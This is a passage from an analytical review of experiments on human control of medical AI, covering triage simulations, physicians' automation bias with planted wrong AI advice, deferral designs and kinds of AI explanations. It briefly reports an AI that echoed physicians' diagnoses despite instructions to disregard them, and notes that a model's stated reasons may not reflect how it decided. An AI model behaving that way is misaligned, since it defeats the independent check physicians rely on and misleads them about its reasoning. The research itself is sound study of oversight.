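The professionals disliked supervised autonomy. They could not overrule the program, did not feel part of a team, and felt little responsibility for the program's decisions. Six of the seven ranked it last, and the other liked it only on condition that the human could overrule the program. None felt that the questionnaire had given them control, even those who saw the program follow their answers.

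Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel in control when the effects of their control appear quickly, and feel less in control and less responsible when the effects appear much later. The interviews fit that conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the professionals minded the lack of a veto more than the delay, since only the design with delayed effects lacked one. The professionals also all tried the designs in the same order and may have been tired by the last one, supervised autonomy.

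### Explanations that nobody had time to read

All three designs offered explanations. Depending on the design, the program could report its confidence, the patient features that mattered most, or why it chose one decision over another.

The professionals hardly used the program's explanations during the task. Several said that reading them took too long, and some left patients with the program without looking at the explanation. One who tried to read them under supervised autonomy said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". In interviews afterwards, they all called the explanations useful. A hospital that only surveyed its physicians about explanations would get a favourable answer but learn little about whether physicians use them.

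When physicians did ask for reasons, it was usually because the program had disagreed with them. A physician who makes the same error as the program would have no disagreement to prompt the question.

Van der Waa and colleagues suspect automation bias. The explanations were meant to keep people from trusting the program too much, but those who already trusted it saw no need to read them. Time pressure would also lead people to skip the explanations, and seven interviews are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

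### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues wanted to measure control as well as ask participants about it. They recruited 21 adults with higher education, aged 27 on average, and excluded anyone who studied or worked in medicine. Each participant first did a round alone, then one with each design in random order. The researchers split meaningful human control into three parts.

*Subjective control* is the control people experience. Participants rated statements about their overview, the time pressure and the quality of their decisions. Afterwards, they also said how content they were with the decision for each of four randomly chosen patients.

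*Normative control* is the power to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority. It was measured as the share of decisions that complied with the guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience had judged in advance which options were acceptable for each patient.

*Moral control* is the power to make the team act on one's own values, so it is closest to the tracking condition. A decision scored +1 if it matched the participant's questionnaire answers, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it did neither.

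| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Self-rated control | No significant difference between designs |
| Contentment with decisions | No significant difference between designs |
| Guideline compliance | Highest with divided cases, then advice; supervised autonomy did not differ significantly from working alone |
| Match with personal values | Close to zero throughout: 0.12 with advice, −0.22 with divided cases, −0.14 under supervised autonomy |
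| Moral load (reluctance and discomfort about choices) | Lower under supervised autonomy than in any other round |
| Simulated survivors | More with advice and divided cases than under supervised autonomy |

Compliance was low, at 54 per cent of decisions overall, which is unsurprising when there are too few beds to give patients the care the guidelines prescribe.

### What the compliance result supports

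The most interesting result is that dividing the cases produced a better score than supervised autonomy. Both designs used a program with the same scoring rule, so participants' decisions could explain the difference. This would be good evidence for deferral, since it would mean people improved the result on cases where the program's scores were close or beds had run out.

A flaw in the experiment weakens this reading. The researchers prepared four series of 16 patients and used each series for only one design, so all participants saw one set of patients when cases were divided and another under supervised autonomy. The researchers tried to make the series similar, but if one contained more clear-cut patients, compliance would rise in that design regardless of who made the decisions. Rotating the series between designs would have ruled this out.

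Another problem with the nurse's judgements is that he assessed each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe participants who sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse off. This could be sensible triage, but it counted as a violation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how often participants did this or whether it worked.

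The program could also lose points by following a participant's instructions. If a participant wanted age or profession to count, the program applied that preference instead of the guideline. The resulting decision could break the guidelines, so normative and moral control can conflict.

Good compliance is weak evidence of control, as Van den Bosch and colleagues say, because a team can follow the rules without the human causing it to. The results do not report how many patients the program passed on, how many the participants took back, or whether those decisions improved, all of which would be useful to know.

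### Why the moral measure found nothing

Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to their questionnaire, although such scores would normally suggest that participants' values had no effect on what happened to patients. They think that asking people directly whether age or marriage should matter does not make them reflect deeply enough, and that vivid situations would reveal more about their values.

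Shallow answers may explain the results in rounds where participants decided for themselves, but they cannot explain the result for supervised autonomy, where the program made every decision using the same answers that the measure checked it against. A program that followed those answers should have matched them, however shallow they were, yet it scored −0.14. Symptoms, fitness and the shortage of beds probably outweighed the stated preferences, or the scoring was too crude to detect them. Either way, the measure did not detect people's values even when the designers had programmed them in, so its scores of zero for the other designs are not evidence that moral control was absent.

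### The abstract and the results

According to the abstract, participants who received advice from the AI or gave it tasks felt more engaged, could exercise more control and complied better with the guidelines, but the support for these three claims differs greatly.

The tests support the claim about compliance, subject to the problem with the patient series. The claim about engagement has some support, since participants liked supervised autonomy least and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. The claim about control is the weakest, because participants' own ratings of control did not differ significantly between designs and the moral measure showed no difference either. The claim holds only if "control" means guideline compliance or being allowed to decide.

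The conclusion also goes further than the results. Van den Bosch and colleagues write that their measurements of subjective control could detect differences between designs, and cite ratings of how believable, engaging and morally burdensome people found each one. But their methods section lists those ratings separately, as perceptions of the task. They also write that people are more likely to be discontent with decisions under supervised autonomy, although that difference was not significant.

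These results do not show that the designs felt the same to participants. The test of self-rated control used only 19 participants' ratings, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. The ratings were also indirect, because none of the statements participants rated was about feeling in control. One was that their decisions had led to a good distribution of care, and Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that someone could agree with it despite having little or no control over the AI.

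### An adviser with a bias

In both TNO experiments, the advice design left every decision to the human. A related experiment in Birgit van der Stigchel's thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), tested what that protects against. Participants did pandemic triage, some with a biased AI and others with an unbiased one, and the AI gave advice but no explanations.

The participants did not resist the bias or correct for it in the team's decisions, so it reached patients even though the participants had full final authority and could reject any piece of advice. In a later journal article, *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) also asked whether keeping a human in the loop is enough to ensure unbiased decisions.

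A slight bias towards one group shows up only when someone compares many patients, as with the chest-film program's weakness behind the collarbone. The experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped, because none of its participants received any.

### When people can take decisions back

The firefighting experiment in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* measured how often people use a right to take decisions back, which the triage studies did not report. Participants searched a burning building with a program, and the decisions included whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim.

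The program predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas fitted to a survey of 54 people. It handed a decision over to the participant when the prediction exceeded a threshold. Each participant worked with a cautious version, which had a threshold of 3.5 and handed over 71 per cent of decisions, and a more autonomous version, which had a threshold of 5.0 and handed over 19 per cent. With either version, participants could take over a decision from the program or hand one back.

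Survey respondents became uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a sensitivity of about 4.2. By that standard, the more autonomous version should have left decisions rated between 4.2 and 5.0 to a human, but it kept them. Participants took back about 27 per cent of these decisions on average. The experimenters infer that people struggled to act on their responsibility. Some may instead have trusted the program, since participants who did not intervene mostly said they found it competent, predictable and ethical. Leaving a decision with the program was also not necessarily a mistake, because the 4.2 threshold is an average of other people's comfort.

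Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the two versions, although one deferred nearly four times as many decisions as the other. If a hospital changed the threshold at which its AI defers, many physicians might not notice that they were deciding far fewer cases. Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the cautious version and 11 the more autonomous one.

Participants who saw the possible consequences of a decision took back more decisions than those who saw which features had produced the rating or who got no additional information. With the more autonomous version, the difference grew as decisions became more sensitive. One participant who had seen the consequences said that a machine should not make highly sensitive decisions. The overall association between explanations and interventions was small, but it suggests that people are more likely to step in when an explanation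 describes what might happen to someone. If an AI kept the woman's film, a radiologist might be more likely to open it after reading that a missed cancer in a 61-year-old with a month's cough may go untreated than after reading a list of image features.

The experiment also measured meaningful human control with a single score, based on participants' feeling of control, grasp of the situation, understanding of the program, interventions and sense of responsibility. The score was the lowest of these five measures, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. The lowest was most often understanding of the program. Participants averaged 51 out of 100 with the cautious version and 47 with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect on the score.

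### What laypeople and simulations leave open

Most of these participants had no professional knowledge of triage. A layperson may have no basis for disagreeing with a recommendation, whereas a physician may recognise one that makes no sense. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that people with triage experience might have controlled the AI better. But physicians who are used to reliable software might question it less.

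Medical training does not always protect clinicians from biased advice. In *Just Following AI Orders*, an experiment on mental health emergencies, clinicians and non-experts both decided without bias when they had no advice, but a biased algorithm that recommended what to do influenced both groups. A finding about laypeople may therefore hold for physicians too, but researchers have to test it on physicians, as Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) did when they asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival of 59 critically ill patients with an AI's advice.

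The simulations also leave out much of what shapes a physician's decision. No participant could harm a patient, face a lawsuit or have to explain a decision to a family. Sessions lasted an hour or two, too short for participants to learn where the AI tends to fail or to become careless, as they might after months of correct results. The triage program used an invented health model to determine whether patients improved or died. The researchers do not claim the model is medically valid, so the survival figures are not evidence about real patients.

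Participants saw patients deteriorate within minutes, which gave them a reason to decide quickly and leave explanations unread. A radiologist with many scans to read is also under pressure, but the consequences of a missed cancer may not appear for a year, and the radiologist may never hear of them. If van der Waa and colleagues are right that people feel less responsible when effects are delayed, radiologists may feel less responsible for scans that an AI reads than the participants felt for their simulated patients.

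Neither experiment comparing the three designs included a correct answer for each patient. The nurse's judgements came closest, but they ignored the number of free beds. The researchers could therefore measure how participants felt and how often the team followed the guidelines, but not whether participants rejected the AI's wrong decisions more often than its right ones.

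## Experiments on whether physicians correct a wrong AI

To measure how often physicians correct a wrong AI, researchers give them cases with known answers, include some wrong AI outputs, and leave every final decision to the physician. For example, if researchers knew that a shadow on a woman's chest film was cancer, they could show radiologists the film with an AI rating of "normal" and count how many reported the shadow anyway.

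### What to count

These experiments need to measure physicians' accuracy without AI, with correct AI output, and with wrong AI output. Suppose radiologists find 70 of 100 cancers alone, 85 when the AI marks them, and 60 when the AI rates the films normal. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 25 points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10 points compared with having no AI. The other 15 points are the benefit the radiologists would have gained from correct advice. An experiment without an unaided group can measure only the 25-point gap.

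Average accuracy also doesn't show whether physicians changed their minds in individual cases. Campagner and colleagues therefore classify each case by whether the physician's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were right. When the physician and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, there are four possible combinations.

| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | What the physician did |
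|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a correct judgement (automation bias) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected a correction (under-reliance) |

Researchers can fill in this table only if they record what the physician thought before seeing the AI's output, and many experiments don't.

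### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians who use a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished.

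Half the physicians could see the six original recommendations, and the other half could see a version in which the researchers had put errors into three of them. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to gave average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9 per cent to physicians who received the original advice and 73.3 per cent to those who received the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the original advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice.

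These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in reasoning scores comes entirely from the other three, where the gap would average about 23 points. Also, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, and the rest could not have been misled by it.

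No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It compared the final answers of two groups, so it does not show how often physicians gave up a correct diagnosis of their own. Every physician had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial also cannot show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect them from flawed advice.

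### Wrong predictions about breathless patients

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured clinicians' accuracy without AI help in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of acute respiratory failure are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have any combination of them. For each written case, based on a real patient, the clinician decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, which are the standard treatments for the three conditions respectively.

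Every clinician treated three patients alone and then six with a real prediction model. In three of those six cases, the model was wrong about at least one of the causes. One group of clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the program withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the causes whose predictions the program would withhold. About a ninth of those predictions were correct.

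| | Clinician alone | Sees the prediction | Program withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians' accuracy was 50 per cent, which is 12 percentage points lower than when they worked alone and no better than chance for a yes-or-no decision. These cases were hard even without the AI, and clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so fatigue may explain part of the drop. But the AI's errors increased both unneeded treatments and missed ones, which would not have happened if the AI had no influence on clinicians' decisions.

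### Correct judgements that pathologists gave up

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) first asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue without AI. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI's figure on the screen. The AI was a working program that made its own errors. It detected cells very accurately in about half the images and made many mistakes in the rest.

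A genetic test of the tumour needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of that percentage as correct if it was right about whether the sample met the minimum. In about 7 per cent of all estimates made with AI, an expert who had been correct alone followed an incorrect AI estimate and got the answer wrong. An earlier review found rates of 6 to 11 per cent in other medical fields.

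The seven per cent is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. In those cases, no expert could give up a correct judgement to a wrong AI, so the rate was higher among the cases where this could happen. If, for illustration, a correct expert faced a wrong AI in a fifth of the estimates, the experts would have given way in about a third of those cases. However, people who estimate the same image twice often give different figures, and the experiment had no second round without AI, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI.

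Giving up a correct judgement does not require blind trust either. Suppose an image has 20 per cent tumour cells, the pathologist first says 20, and the AI says 40. If she splits the difference and says 30, she has crossed the line and her estimate is now wrong. Researchers express this shift as the *weight of advice*:

*(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

Here it is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Giving a well-meant, independent second opinion the same weight as one's own is usually sensible, and in the experiment the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate, but they went wrong by also giving weight to its figure on images where they should have ignored it.

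### Earlier experiments with mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which the drop was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI, but the researchers had made up the ratings. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

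| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in radiologists' accuracy between correct and wrong AI suggestions includes both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

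In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, the AI failed to mark cancers rather than suggesting wrong ratings, which makes the study closer to the case of the woman with the cough. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The study was small and its cases included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that the absence of an AI prompt can reassure a radiologist who would otherwise have found the cancer.

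People may mislead physicians as easily as AI does. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy whichever label it had. Warning physicians about AI would therefore address only part of the problem.

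### Novices and experts

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between novices and experts. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The ten early-stage residents chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. The ten advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7 and 89.3 per cent of cases.

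The danger was greatest when the AI underestimated a cancer's risk. Early-stage residents recommended the right step for 23 of 25 cancers when the AI's estimate was correct, but for only 12 of 25 when it was wrong. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 among advanced residents, who seem to have recognised that something was wrong.

These advanced residents may have resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists because they read written reports, in which someone had already described the lump and its edges. An advanced resident can check such a description against what she has learned and see that a low risk makes no sense. A radiologist reading an image has to notice the abnormality before he can use it to reject the AI's rating. The errors in the Turkish experiment were also large. Its results are therefore weak evidence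 that a senior radiologist would catch the faint shadow on the woman's film.

The other experiments point to a smaller benefit from training. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians, who have longer training, though the researchers did not design the study to test that difference. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their own estimates, but relying less helps only when the AI is wrong.

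### Rejecting correct advice

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, also included in Sánchez's review, 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases with their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians with access to it would have done much better on these cases by copying its answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

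*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tried to measure how often physicians distrust correct AI outputs and trust wrong ones. Physicians ranked outputs by how willing they would be to rely on them, and the researchers counted an output as trusted only if it ranked first. When the model, GPT-o3, could use tools, physicians distrusted 4.6 per cent of the correct outputs and trusted 23.9 per cent of the wrong ones. Without tools, the figures were 52.9 and 27.4 per cent. The 52.9 per cent may overstate distrust, because a correct output ranked second counted as distrusted even if the physician would have been happy to use it. The ranking also recorded intentions rather than decisions about patients.

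*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, 2023) provides the strongest case that physicians underuse good advice. The experiment varied whether professional radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently improve them, even though radiologists should have benefited from properly combining the predictions with their own readings.

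Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated it as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same image. If a collarbone partly hides a shadow, both the radiologist and the AI may miss it. The AI's "normal" rating then adds little to her own impression that the film is normal, but it may make her much more confident.

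From this they conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best for either the AI or the radiologist to decide a case alone, and rarely best to give the radiologist the AI's advice. A radiologist who discounts the advice of a clearly better AI loses some of its accuracy and spends time doing so, while one who is better than the AI may be led by its advice to change a sound judgement. Rajpurkar's later proposal with Topol to divide cases builds on the same concern.

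These findings are compatible with automation bias. A pathologist who always moves her estimate halfway towards the AI's adjusts too little when the AI is right and too much when it is wrong. Changing how much she trusts the AI overall would reduce one error but increase the other. She needs a way to identify which outputs are wrong, or a procedure that doesn't rely on her identifying them.

### Physician first or AI first

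In one arrangement, the physician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this with showing the AI's analysis first in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, conducted in 2024 and 2025. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. In one group, the AI gave its analysis at the start. In the other, physicians wrote their answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them.

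| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first answers, before any AI | 75% | not reported |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |

Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, whether they or the AI went first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who went first took 57 seconds longer per case, which could also be chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, that difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

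This result seems to count against having physicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but the researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 per cent, so physicians would tend to score better in whichever order led them to follow it more. The trial cannot show whether the result would be reversed if the AI were wrong.

Everett and colleagues also checked whether the AI's second opinion was as independent as it was meant to be. All three of a physician's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 3 per cent of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48 per cent when it had already been given the physician's answers, even though it was instructed to disregard them. A physician who is wrong may therefore see her mistake repeated in the AI's list and take it as confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by giving the AI the case without her answers and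 adding them only for the comparison.

Committing first also leaves a record of what the physician thought. After physicians in that group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that kept such records could count how often the AI's analysis improved its physicians' answers and how often it made them worse.

### Withholding, warning and slowing down

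Withholding doubtful AI outputs should protect physicians from them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 crossover study in which automation bias contributed to nearly half the errors clinicians made with AI. The researchers who ran the study reported that suppressing some of the AI's output reduced errors. The clinicians they interviewed denied having been misled.

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, withholding wrong predictions worked only partly. Unneeded treatment returned to the rate for clinicians working alone, but clinicians failed to give needed treatment 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent alone. They may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Or the causes that the AI did show may have come to mind more easily. The overall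 gain from withholding, from 50 to 55 per cent, is uncertain because the researchers compared each group only with unaided work, not with the other group.

Deferral models that rely on physicians' past error rates would not account for this change. The harm appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice. Their rate of missed treatment was 13 points above their unaided rate, compared with 2 points for clinicians who had used it. Experience with such tools might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

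*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of warnings that left the AI's advice visible. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy score averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

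That is a useful gain, but it may not mean that the physicians' own judgement improved. They may have followed the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error. They may be good at detecting errors that researchers put in by hand but worse at detecting those a language model makes on its own, since different models can miss the same errors.

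A system could also force a pause, for example by blocking the sign-off button for half a minute. Rosbach and colleagues did not test a forced pause, but they did test time pressure by giving the pathologists only ten seconds for half the images. The pathologists did not give up correct judgements more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger and they relied more on the AI. Extra time might therefore make these errors smaller without preventing them, and a physician could wait out a compulsory pause without reconsidering the case.

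Physicians may correct more AI errors if disagreeing takes less effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. The participants were not treating patients, but radiologists face a similar choice when they have to justify rejecting an AI's finding but not accepting it.

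### Half the outputs wrong, and no patients

In both ChatGPT trials, half the recommendations contained errors, and 12 of the 40 test suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong. A program that erred so often would not stay in use for long, so wrong outputs would harm fewer patients in practice than these experiments suggest. Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right about 37 percentage points less often with a wrong suggestion than with a correct one. At that rate, 300 wrong suggestions in 1,000 would lead to about 110 additional errors, and 10 would lead to about four.

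That calculation assumes that physicians catch the same share of errors regardless of how common errors are, but they may well catch a smaller share when errors are rare. Someone who finds a mistake in every other recommendation soon becomes suspicious, while a radiologist who has seen 200 correct ratings in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Participants also know that researchers are studying them, and those in the first ChatGPT trial had more than 12 minutes per case. The experiments may therefore overestimate how many wrong outputs a physician would catch in routine practice.

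The absence of real patients could distort the results in either direction. As in the triage simulations, mistakes harm nobody and lead to no lawsuits. But physicians working from a written case also cannot examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for another test, as they could on a ward. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked whether physicians copied what a chatbot had written. A computer model could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which the researchers took as strong evidence against direct copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, and the researchers planted no errors to see how physicians responded when it was wrong.

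Testing physicians at realistic error rates would be expensive. If 1 per cent of outputs were wrong, researchers would need 10,000 readings to observe 100 responses to wrong outputs. They could instead insert a few false AI ratings into a radiologist's normal work, as long as someone stopped the resulting reports before they reached a patient.

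## Studies of what happens when physicians ask for reasons

A radiologist who doubts an AI's rating can ask for the reasons behind it. Those reasons make the radiologist's final authority more effective if they expose the AI's mistakes, but they could also make a wrong rating more convincing.

### What physicians say they want

For *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road* (2022), Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues asked 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium to react aloud to descriptions of imaginary decision-support systems. Almost all wanted to keep final responsibility. For them, this required feeling in charge, having a general idea of what the AI's advice was based on, and being able to overrule it at any time.

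According to Van Cauwenberge and colleagues, feeling in control mattered more to these physicians than actually being in control. A system might therefore satisfy them by attaching a plausible explanation to every result, even if the explanations never exposed an error. Many also preferred a system that required physicians to give a reason for overriding it, and one thought this would prevent unsafe decisions. Omeljančiuk and colleagues worry about such workflows because they make agreeing easier than disagreeing.

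In interviews conducted before the release of ChatGPT, one physician complained that with an AI "it ends with a suggestion", whereas he could ask a colleague for reasons and respond to them. A language model can now hold such a conversation, but the reasons it gives may not explain how it reached its answer.

In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) asked ten physicians how they would use an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. Nine said they would start with the patient's summary, check their thinking against a medical algorithm, and consult the AI last. But most also said they would ignore the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. Physicians who do this gain nothing from consulting the AI, since it can only confirm what they already think. However, these physicians were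 only predicting their own behaviour, and in the experiments with planted errors, many physicians followed an AI that was wrong.

The ten physicians treated everything on the screen as the AI's explanation, including the patient's record and the reference works. One said that if the AI's reasoning left out a known risk of a drug, he would doubt everything else on the screen.

Staff interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted reasons more for a difficult diagnosis than for assigning a bed, and two thought junior staff needed them most. Junior staff may also be the least able to judge those reasons. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about wrong answers that sound confident, and a consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor might not feel able to question one.

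### What clinicians asked to see

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study of developers at a Norwegian hospital as they built software around a model that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers learned more from watching clinicians than from interviewing them. The clinicians could not say in advance what explanations they would need, so the developers showed them predictions for real infants without explanations and waited for questions.

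The program predicted a 1 per cent risk for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. It predicted the same risk for the second infant, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them, whom the paper calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

The developers had expected questions about how the model worked, but instead they built a graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds of video. The third infant's overall risk was 8 per cent, and the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed those seconds, saw a clenched fist, and explained that a clenched fist without other signs was usually a coincidence. For the eighth infant, the program predicted a 76 per cent risk, but the clinicians judged the risk to be low. Hanne wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and assessed the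 child's movements further. The clinicians kept their conclusion but decided to watch the child more closely.

The graph shows the clinician where to look but gives no argument, so she judges the movements herself. It could therefore help her find the program's mistakes as well as her own. The case study is not evidence that it did, because it covered only nine infants and three clinicians, who saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is between one and two years old, so nobody yet knew who was right about the eighth infant.

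### How systems produce reasons

Each kind of reason can reveal some errors but not others. The table applies the common kinds to the film of the woman with the cough.

| Kind of reason | What the radiologist might see | Error it can reveal | Error it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions (a heatmap) | Colour over the parts of the film that most influenced the rating | The rating depends on something outside the lungs | The program missed a shadow, and the area is blank |
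| Feature weights | How much her age or cough raised or lowered the estimated risk | The record has the wrong age | The program never received an important fact |
| Confidence figure | A 3 per cent chance of cancer | The program is unsure | The program is confident and wrong |
| Similar past cases | Earlier films that the program treats as alike | The earlier patients differ from her in an obvious way | The resemblance is superficial |
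| Contrast | Why "normal" and not "refer for a CT scan" | The argument against a scan contains a false claim | The right diagnosis was not among the options |
| Written answer | "The lungs are clear and the heart is of normal size" | The text contradicts the film | The text had no influence on the rating |

A common way to make a heatmap is to calculate how strongly the result would respond to small changes in each part of the image, then colour the parts where the response is strongest. Feature weights divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. If the average patient's predicted risk is 2 per cent and one woman's is 3 per cent, the weights might be +1.6 percentage points for her age, +0.4 for her cough and −1.0 for never having smoked, which add up to the difference of 1 point.

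*Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* classifies explanations by the question they answer. A contrastive explanation explains why the system chose one option over the one the physician usually chooses. A counterfactual explanation describes what would happen if an input were different. The radiologist could ask whether the rating would change if the woman had coughed up blood. Rerunning the program with that fact added would directly test the tracking condition. A chest-film program that reads only the image would give the same rating, and he would learn that her symptoms had not affected it.

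A language model can produce any of these explanations as text. It can also predict, without being rerun, what it would have done with different facts, but the prediction may be wrong.

### A heatmap over the wrong part of the film

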